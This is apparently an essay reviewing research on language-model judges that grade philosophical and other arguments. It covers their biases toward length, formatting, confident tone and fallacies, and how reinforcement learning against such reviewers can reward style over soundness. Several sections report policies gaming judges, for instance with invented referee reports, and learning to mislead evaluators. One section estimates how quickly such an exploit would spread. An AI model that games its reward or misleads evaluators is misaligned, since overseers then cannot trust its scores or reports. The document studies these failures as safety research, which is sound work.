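Neither the pairwise study nor the speech benchmark shows whether model judges respond to the arguments or to their delivery. The annotators gave each speech a single rating for how good it was as an opening speech, so a judge could match their ratings by responding to the delivery, the arguments or both. Some of the low scores are mildly reassuring. Qwen-72B gave an average of about 1.5 to speeches by GPT-2, an early language model whose text may flow well but argue badly. People scored those speeches almost two points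 higher. The gap was smaller for some speeches assembled from human-written arguments.

Ocampo and colleagues asked about logic and rhetoric separately, and Llama-70B matched the crowdworkers equally often on both (53%). But a judge that gave the same answer to both questions could get this result if the crowdworkers also usually answered both the same way.

More direct evidence comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), in which two sizes of Google's Gemma-4 compared 15,000 pairs of short arguments on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. When the overall verdict favoured one argument, the verdict on any single aspect, including logic, favoured the other at most 1.2% of the time.

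The better-reasoned argument may also have been better presented in nearly every pair. But the judge gave all four verdicts in one response, so they may instead reflect a single overall impression. Asking for a separate logic score therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge assesses logic on its own.

### Adding one cue at a time

A better way to find out what a judge rewards is to change one feature and keep the argument fixed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) points out that an unbiased judge's average score should then stay the same.

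*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, the broadest recent test of this kind. It uses pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. For stylistic cues, one model removed the cue from the better answer and added it to the worse one, and a second model discarded pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better. The table gives the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. Selene-1-Mini was trained specifically to judge, and Skywork-Reward-V2 is a reward model that outputs a single number.

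| Judge | Extra length | Citations or claims of authority | Attractive formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 5.9 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 23.9 | 21.6 | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama version) | 15.5 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 6.3 |

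Length and formatting misled the stronger judges most, and invented authority misled them least. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs again poorly predicted how well a judge resisted the cues. Another reward model was as accurate as Skywork-Reward-V2 (83%), but the cues reversed its correct verdicts twice as often.

The percentages make the harm look larger than it was, because rewriting also corrected some wrong verdicts. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell by more than 21.

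The answers were also general chatbot replies rather than philosophical arguments. A change of tone can alter the claim, as it did in some of the confident and cautious versions of scientific papers.

Mathematics avoids this problem because a persuasive remark can't affect whether a solution is correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that adding an appeal to authority raised the average score in 18 of 24 combinations of judge and test set, while an appeal to pity raised it in only seven. Where the appeal to authority raised the score, the average increase was only 2.5%, but training can amplify small biases.

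### Fallacies in fluent prose

For philosophy, the most useful test would give a judge two equally fluent versions of an argument, one valid and the other containing a fallacy. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a related test of whether models stick to their own correct answers. They took 1,952 factual questions and had other models use ten kinds of fallacy to argue persuasively for a wrong answer to each. A tested model first had to answer a question correctly and keep its answer when the false claim was stated without an argument. It then read up to three fallacious arguments and answered again after each.

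The largest Llama 3.1 model resisted all three arguments in 77% of cases on average, but in only 29% when the fallacy was equivocation, which shifts the meaning of a word partway through an argument. It resisted a straw man 57% of the time. Both fallacies matter in philosophy, where disputes often depend on what a word means and what an opponent claimed. DeepSeek-V3 resisted equivocation 92% of the time on one of the question sets.

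The persuasive texts contained invented facts as well as fallacies, so a model might have changed its answer because it believed the invented facts. A control text that argued validly from the same false facts would help separate the two explanations. The models were also older, and Shen and colleagues measured whether they kept their own answers, not how they would grade the arguments.

### Human readers and irrelevant mathematics

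People also give credit for presentation. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. Eriksson added to one of them a sentence from an unrelated paper, with an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the research higher when the abstract included the equation. Eriksson didn't find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, who presumably were less impressed by it. Because the experiment used only two abstracts, it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its usual size.

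For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 political debates among 13 computer science students and nine versions of three language models. Crowdworkers then read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, giving 9,702 judgments. All nine model versions ranked above every student in persuasiveness. But the students were competitive under the formal rules of the debate, where a speaker lost by conceding or by withdrawing the original claim.

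Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between rhetorical fluency and logical strength. But the formal rules don't test whether an argument is sound, and a stubborn debater with bad arguments can avoid conceding. The experiment shows that persuading readers and winning under these rules are different skills, but not that the readers preferred bad reasoning.

Style can also make bad reasoning harder to notice. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that people were worse at identifying fallacies after a language model had reframed the arguments emotionally, although they found the arguments only slightly more convincing. A human check on a model judge is therefore most useful when the readers have the training and time to examine the argument itself.

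### Training a model on its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether rewarding good arguments would improve a model's moral judgment. They extracted dilemmas from four novels, *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each dilemma, a program checked a formal description of the situation *P* and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. It had to be possible to fulfil either duty in the situation but not both:

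*P* ∧ *D*₁ and *P* ∧ *D*₂ can be true, but *P* ∧ *D*₁ ∧ *D*₂ cannot.

The surgeon's promise and the stranger's life would pass this check. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The check rules out easy compromises, but it can't represent that one duty outweighs another, which a moral argument often has to establish.

The policy was a Gemma-4 model with about 4 billion parameters, and it also served as its own judge. Training worked like this:

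1. The policy wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics.
2. The same model compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. A statistical model turned the results into a score for each argument, with a deduction for being longer than the others in its group.
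4. The scores served as the rewards, and training acted directly only on the visible answer, not on the reasoning the model wrote first.

The judge's instructions listed 15 dimensions of quality. Four concerned logic, including whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Six concerned rhetoric, including clarity, credibility and emotional appeal. Four concerned dialectic, including whether the argument answered foreseeable objections. The last was overall quality, and the reward was based only on the judge's verdict on that dimension.

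Before training, this judge agreed with people reasonably well. When it chose the same argument in both orders, people had preferred that argument 78.5% of the time. The figure was 93.3% where people's preference was strongest and 55.0% where they were nearly evenly divided.

When the policy returned to the same dilemmas in the second half of training, it used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. It also made fewer concessions with words like "although" and drew more conclusions with words like "thus". This shift appeared under all five moral theories. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style that the researchers measured.

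Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite the deduction for length. The deduction compared each answer only with the others in its group, so it couldn't stop all eight from growing together.

We don't know whether the arguments themselves got better or worse, because no humans assessed them. The researchers instead tested the policy on other moral tasks. The table gives percentages, and its third column is for the untrained model with four chosen examples of good responses in its prompt.

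| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both perspectives | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not tested |

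The policy became more direct and more consistent, but it did not side with the storyteller any less. It also accepted the user's framing more often and became slightly worse at understanding fables. The framing row is the least reliable because the evaluated model scored its own replies. A larger model that rescored the same replies also found an increase, but it put the level before training at 54.3% instead of 5.2%.

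### Why consistency is not validity

A verdict is consistent, in the sense measured here, if it stays the same when the options swap places, and valid if the reasons support it. Inconsistency is evidence of error if every dilemma has one right answer. When a model's verdict flips on a share φ of the dilemmas, exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those is wrong, so at least φ/2 of all its verdicts are wrong. Reducing φ from 14.3% to 6.6% would lower this minimum from about 7.2% to 3.3%.

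But the flip rate sets no useful maximum on how often a model is wrong. A model that always recommends keeping a promise, whatever is at stake, never flips but could be wrong every time. Training can remove flips by making the model weigh the reasons more carefully or by giving it a simple habit, and we can't tell which from the flip rate.

Consistency on one task didn't even carry over to another. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked the trained policy to judge pairs of human-written arguments, its verdict changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Training barely changed how often the policy sided with the storyteller from both perspectives, which is another kind of inconsistency.

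The researchers suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the easiest premise available, often the one the user supplied. The four examples fit this explanation, since they made the untrained model the most decisive and also far more willing to accept the user's framing. But the researchers haven't tested whether the two tendencies rise together during training. They trained only one small policy, once in each of three versions, though all three became more consistent but no less inclined to side with the storyteller.

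## What would training against an AI reviewer do to philosophical writing?

Training against an AI reviewer would probably make philosophical arguments sound more finished without making them much better, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The prediction has four steps:

1. An AI reviewer rewards some features of philosophical prose whether or not the argument is good.
2. The policy already writes those features some of the time.
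3. Training makes them more common.
4. Nobody notices, because no hidden label shows the quality *V* falling behind the score *f*.

Evidence for the first two steps comes from science papers, school essays and one study of philosophical definitions. A small experiment on moral arguments supports the third step. The fourth is mostly extrapolated from mathematics, where researchers could tell that quality had fallen only because they had the right answers.

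### A bad argument in better prose

Take this argument about promises to the dead:

> An act wrongs a person only if that person has a complaint against it. A person has a complaint only if they are able to make one. The dead can't make complaints. So breaking a promise to someone who has died doesn't wrong them.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is false. If a guardian spends a baby's inheritance, the baby has a complaint years before it can voice it. The premise sounds acceptable because "complaint" can mean a grievance or the act of voicing it.

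The table shows five things an author could add, none of which repairs the premise.

| Cue | Added text | When the same move improves a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Signposting | "I first set out the argument, then defend it against an objection." | The argument is long enough for readers to get lost |
| Objection and reply | "Some will object that we feel guilty about breaking such promises. But guilt is often misplaced." | The objection is the best one available (here, the baby) |
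| Hedge | "It seems plausible that a person has a complaint only if they are able to make one." | The author is unsure and weakens the conclusion to match |
| Notation | "Let *C*(*x*) mean that *x* has a complaint, and *M*(*x*) that *x* can make one. Then *C*(*x*) → *M*(*x*)." | Ordinary wording hides an ambiguity |
| Claim of rigour | "The argument is deductively valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise." | Readers might doubt that the conclusion follows |

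The claim of rigour is even true. It just draws attention to the part of the argument that was never in doubt.

The last column shows why these cues are so hard to penalize. A developer can block colons without losing anything, but a penalty on objections and replies would also punish the author who thought of the baby. To tell a useful objection from an empty one, a judge has to work out which premise it attacks and whether a better objection exists, and a judge that could do this reliably wouldn't need the penalty.

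Raters can at least score padding separately. The dataset of rated critiques by Cooper and colleagues includes a rating for "dead weight", the share of a critique that has nothing to do with criticising the position. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an error formula for testing model judges on this dataset. For critiques that aren't badly unclear, the formula assigns a weight of only 5% to the dead weight rating and 50% to overall quality. A judge could therefore miss padding completely and still get a good result if its overall ratings were close to the human ones.

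### Do AI reviewers reward the wrong things?

Nobody seems to have measured how these five additions affect a philosophy paper's score, and results from other fields are mixed. A nonsensical equation impressed some of Eriksson's human readers. Statements of contribution were common in the successful revisions of machine-learning papers. Heavy hedging lowered those papers' scores, so it might lower a philosophy paper's score too.

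There is better evidence that model judges overrate model-written prose in general. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model received a high-quality paper with one section missing, such as the abstract or conclusion, and wrote a replacement of similar length. Standard model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writing model and the set-up. These preferences are mistakes only if the originals were better. That is likely, because the papers were selected for quality, but not certain, because models are good at writing tidy abstracts.

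*Aligning Autoresearch* also describes a remedy, which was to optimise the judge's rubrics on sections written by experts. The new rubrics scored the human writing higher on test papers. They might have captured what makes expert writing good, but they might also have captured surface differences between expert and model writing. A policy could then earn the reward by copying the surface features of expert writing.

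School essays show a similar gap. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave the maximum of 27 points to 19 of 20 model-written essays on free speech and hate speech, but gave students' essays an average of 18.2. Two human graders gave the students' essays an average of 13.95, and no student got full marks from both. The model that wrote the 20 essays had received guidance based on the grading rubric, so its essays may have deserved high marks, but no human graded them for comparison.

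The evidence closest to philosophy comes from a study of definitions. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model give a counterexample to a definition of a concept such as "friend", and then had another copy repair the definition. A philosopher, a linguist and three philosophy graduate students checked 60 of the counterexamples. On average they judged 32% to be valid, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%.

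Opus erred more often when it accepted a counterexample than when it rejected one. The published counts imply that a human rater disagreed with 53% of its acceptances but only 10% of its rejections. One proposed counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, but Opus said it is and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists in support.

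An AI reviewer that was equally lenient towards every response wouldn't distort training, because training only compares responses within a group. Its errors would distort training if they depended on how a counterexample is written, which Drucker and Mahowald didn't test. The human raters also often disagreed with each other. Pairs of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, and Opus matched the human majority on 68%.

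### How models already revise philosophy

The second step hardly needs an experiment, since models train on philosophy papers, which are full of signposts and replies to objections. But Drucker and Mahowald also tested repeated revision without any training. They had three models from different companies revise philosophical definitions through 50 rounds of counterexample and repair. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after two rounds, but its ratings did not improve after that.

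Part of the reason is that the objections got worse. Opus judged 48% of the first counterexamples valid but only 9% of the last, so by the end the models were mostly adding clauses to answer invalid objections. A policy that learned to include an objection and reply in every paper could easily end up answering invalid objections too.

The judge did penalize the padding when asked to rate conciseness, with Opus's rating falling from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. A reviewer that scores conciseness might therefore discourage some of these cues, if the reward gives that score enough weight.

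### Does training strengthen them?

The best evidence for the third step is an experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, in which a policy judged its own moral arguments and came to write more like someone issuing verdicts. They measured 101 features of style and kept those that changed in the same direction in all three versions of the training. Half of the features they kept had a statistically significant link to the reward, and 82% of those changed in the direction linked to higher reward.

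Two details weaken the result slightly. Use of words like "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, but by only 0.26 after adjusting for length, so most of the increase came with longer answers. Some features, such as bullet points, also became more common even though the reward slightly penalised them.

Two answers to the same dilemma about state executions show what the change can look like. Early in training, the policy wrote that a person has unconditional worth because a person is a rational agent capable of moral self-government. On the second pass, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". The first sentence gives a reason that a utilitarian could dispute, while the second dismisses utilitarian reasoning without giving a reason. Both sentences come from long answers, though, and no expert compared the full arguments.

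### Would a crude exploit win instead?

A policy trained on philosophy might also learn a much cruder exploit, such as the invented assessments that received top marks in experiments by Liu and colleagues. In mathematics, Lyu and colleagues found that the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Signposting would start with far more exposure because it is already common, but a rare pattern can catch up if it earns much more reward each time it appears.

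A rough calculation shows how quickly. Suppose that half of the policy's essays have signposting, and that it adds a fifth of a standard deviation to the score. Suppose also that one essay in 10,000 ends with a fake referee's report, and that this essay always gets by far the highest score in its group of eight. Its advantage is then 2.47, the largest possible in a group of that size. In the simplest model of training, the logarithm of a pattern's odds rises in proportion to its advantage. The fake report's odds must grow from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 7 for it to appear in one essay in eight, which takes

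ln(10,000/7) / 2.47 ≈ 2.9

units of training. In that time, signposting would spread only from 50% of essays to about 64%.

So a crude exploit can succeed even if it is rare, provided the reviewer scores it above an ordinary essay. A fake report might score that high. A lone colon probably wouldn't, because the judges that accepted colons were comparing them with a reference answer, which an essay reviewer doesn't have.

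De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report no such exploit in their moral arguments, but their training run lasted only 48 steps, while the invented assessments took at least 700 steps to become established.

Developers who read some of the essays can block anything that looks absurd, such as a fake report, but they can't block subtler cues such as signposting, so those will remain.

### Hard prompts and graded scores

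In the mathematics experiments, policies exploited judges only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded response in its group. The equivalent for graded essays is a group to which the reviewer gives nearly equal scores. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, so a tiny difference between them becomes a large advantage.

GPT-4.1, for example, gave one of the generated school essays 26 points instead of 27 because of spelling errors. If that essay were in a group with seven others that got 27, its advantage would be −2.47, and each of the others would get 0.35. Training would strongly discourage spelling mistakes but teach the policy nothing about free speech.

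This could be common in philosophy. A capable policy will often write eight competent essays on the same question, and a reviewer that can't judge which argument is best may score them differently because of something superficial. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained without this division, and their policy's style still shifted, so the effect of similar scores could worsen the problem but isn't necessary for it.

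Unlike a yes/no judge, a graded reviewer usually gives a good essay less than the top score, so an author with a good argument can still gain by adding superficial cues.

### When nobody can reward being right

A dispute over a well-known experiment bears on the fourth step. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's preferences, made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. The tasks were programming and answering questions about a story, with an argument for the answer.

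Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reran part of the work for a blog post published by the ICLR conference, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story, so it couldn't identify correct answers.

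With the original set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. The policy had also learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. When the critics then used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model enough of the story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The critics attribute the misleading behaviour in this setting entirely to the lack of access to the story, but one of their own tests counts against that. When they kept the newer model and removed that access again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the added reasoning had already removed the decline, though access to the story explains most of the improvement in accuracy. They also tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

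According to the ICLR post, Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the story as realistic, since human evaluators often can't check everything either. The critics replied that the paper never mentions this choice, and that judges in the earlier work the paper followed had other ways to check an argument. The original result now looks like weak evidence about how developers normally train models, but it is still useful for showing what happens when nobody can reward correctness.

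Philosophy resembles the broken set-up in that no one has the rest of the story, so a developer can't fix the problem by giving the reward model a longer text. But it differs in that a reader can check much of a philosophical argument from the page. For example, the argument about the dead fails because of a counterexample, a baby, that any attentive reader could think of. The danger is greatest for premises that nobody can check this way, such as an intuition about a strange case, because the reviewer has little to go on except how plausible the author makes the intuition sound.

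The experiment also suggests that the fourth step can matter even if quality doesn't fall. The reward could rise while the policy's arguments stayed as good as before, and a developer who saw only the reward would think the arguments were improving.

A decline would also be hard to detect. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues could tell that their policy had become slightly worse at understanding fables because fables have accepted morals, but the dilemmas it trained on had no accepted answers.

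### Could philosophers' ratings fix this?

A developer could instead have professional philosophers rate a model's arguments and train the model on their ratings. Critics reply that this trains the model to persuade philosophers, which isn't the same as being right. The developer could mix in questions with provable answers and penalise the model whenever the philosophers approve a wrong answer. This would discourage misleading arguments on those questions, but a capable model might learn to distinguish questions with provable answers from open ones.

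Wei Dai gives a more general reason to worry in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* Early image generators drew hands with six fingers, but anyone could see the mistake, and developers could always photograph more hands. Philosophy has few good examples to train on and no quick way to produce more, and it is hard to tell whether a model is improving. Dai has since noted that generated hands got much better, which fits the argument because feedback on hands was easy to get.

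A commenter on the post objected that people would easily notice an AI's incompetence at philosophy and wouldn't trust it with important decisions. Dai answered that AIs will be optimised for persuasion and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive arguments. The example above supports Dai, because the argument about the dead looks more competent with all five additions than without them.

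In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that this exchange treats as one: making AIs capable of good philosophy and getting them to actually do it. He argues that advanced AIs will probably become capable eventually, and that getting them to do it is harder. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) The four steps describe a failure of the second kind. A policy might be able to think of the baby, but if the reviewer gives the same score for an easy objection about guilt, training won't favor mentioning the baby.

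Carlsmith also explains why philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects without quick answers. Forecasters can practise on short-term predictions and see how they turn out. In ethics, no event settles the question, and agreement among philosophers doesn't prove them right. The suggested remedies include training on excellent human examples, building better methods of evaluation, and using tools that let researchers inspect a model's reasoning as well as its text. If they worked well enough, these tools would help most to keep polished prose from misleading reviewers.

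Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. The essay puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One of its proposals is that, because good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write, philosophers could train AIs somewhat better than themselves, which could then judge and train the next generation, and so on.

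Many people can see that Derek Parfit was a great moral philosopher without being able to write like him, but they weren't choosing among thousands of texts selected for their ability to impress them. Using each AI to train the next works only if the AIs can still recognize good philosophy under that kind of selection, and each one inherits whatever biases the previous one rewarded. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs and trusting the conclusions on which they converge. This would help against mistakes that differ from one model to another, but models that share a bias would converge on it too.

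The essay's other main proposal, which it credits to Carl Shulman, deals with this problem better. Developers would train AIs with different approaches to reasoning, for instance with more or less weight on intuitions. They would then put philosophical questions to the AI that did best on questions with checkable answers. Signposting wouldn't help an AI get selected, because the selection wouldn't depend on anyone's judgment of philosophical prose. But as Bentham's Bulldog admits, success on checkable questions may not carry over to philosophical ones. For example, an approach could be excellent at forecasting and still start from the wrong intuitions in ethics.

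How well methods from other fields transfer to philosophy depends partly on what kind of discipline philosophy is. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes Williamson's view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics. If he is right, methods that succeed elsewhere are more likely to work in philosophy, and Dai's contrast is too sharp.

### Human referees reward style too

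Defenders of AI reviewers can fairly reply that philosophers have always written for referees with their own tastes. For example, in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the judge Linh Chi Nguyen praised a winning essay for anticipating nearly every objection that came to mind. The essay sometimes noted a problem without solving it, which Nguyen said was worse than an answer but still appreciated.

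Nguyen may well have been right, since an author who admits a weakness gives readers something useful. But a policy rewarded by such a judge could learn to admit weaknesses instead of fixing them. Another judge, the philosopher David Manley, questioned the same essay's central claim about what wisdom is and recommended reading a competing essay alongside it, so a panel of judges with different habits caught something that one judge might have missed.

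The reply shows that the comparison shouldn't be with perfect referees, but not that the two kinds of pressure are equally strong. A philosopher who submits five papers a year and gets two reports on each will receive 300 reports in 30 years, from many different people. A small training run of 300 steps with 256 responses each produces 76,800 scores from one judge. Human authors also have reasons to care about their arguments apart from getting published, whereas a policy in such a run changes only in response to the score.

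### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would need training against an AI reviewer, flaws that the researchers had planted themselves, and philosophers who graded the results without knowing which stage of training they came from. No published study seems to combine all three, although a limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 can't rule one out. The test could work like this:

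1. Philosophers write several hundred short arguments and plant one flaw in half of them, like the false premise about complaints. They record each flaw and keep the record out of training.
2. A policy gets each argument and writes a short paper that either defends it or shows where it fails. An AI reviewer's score is the only reward.
3. A second policy trains on the same arguments but earns its reward by dealing correctly with the planted flaw, or by finding no fault where there is none. A third gets random scores.
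4. At the start and at four later points, the policies write papers about new arguments. Philosophers grade these in mixed order, and record separately whether each paper deals with the planted flaw and how good it is overall.

The second policy would show how much improvement was possible, and the third would show which changes in style happen without the reviewer's influence. The unflawed arguments matter too, because without them a policy could score well by reporting a flaw in every argument.

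Researchers could add a policy that trains with a critic, as Kenton and colleagues did for mathematics. They instructed their critic to look for the one error that made the final answer wrong. A philosophy paper often has no such answer, so the critic would need a different instruction, perhaps to name the weakest premise.

The grading would take a lot of time but is feasible. Detecting a fall from 75% to 60% in the share of papers that deal with the flaw would take about 150 papers on flawed arguments at each point in training. Raters for Cooper and colleagues usually needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique. At ten minutes a paper, with two graders for each, grading at five points would take 250 hours for one policy. Grading longer papers or detecting a smaller fall would take more time.

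The four-step prediction would be right if the reviewer's scores rose while the handling of flaws stalled or got worse, and wrong, at least for flaws like these, if both improved. The philosophers' overall grades might also rise while the papers missed more flaws, which would mean training had produced features that persuade philosophers too. Researchers could check this by having an editor remove the signposts, hedges and other additions from some papers, then having the AI reviewer and new graders score them again.

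Planted flaws have to be mistakes that philosophers already know how to recognise, so we would learn little from the experiment about disputes in which good philosophers disagree about whether a premise is false.
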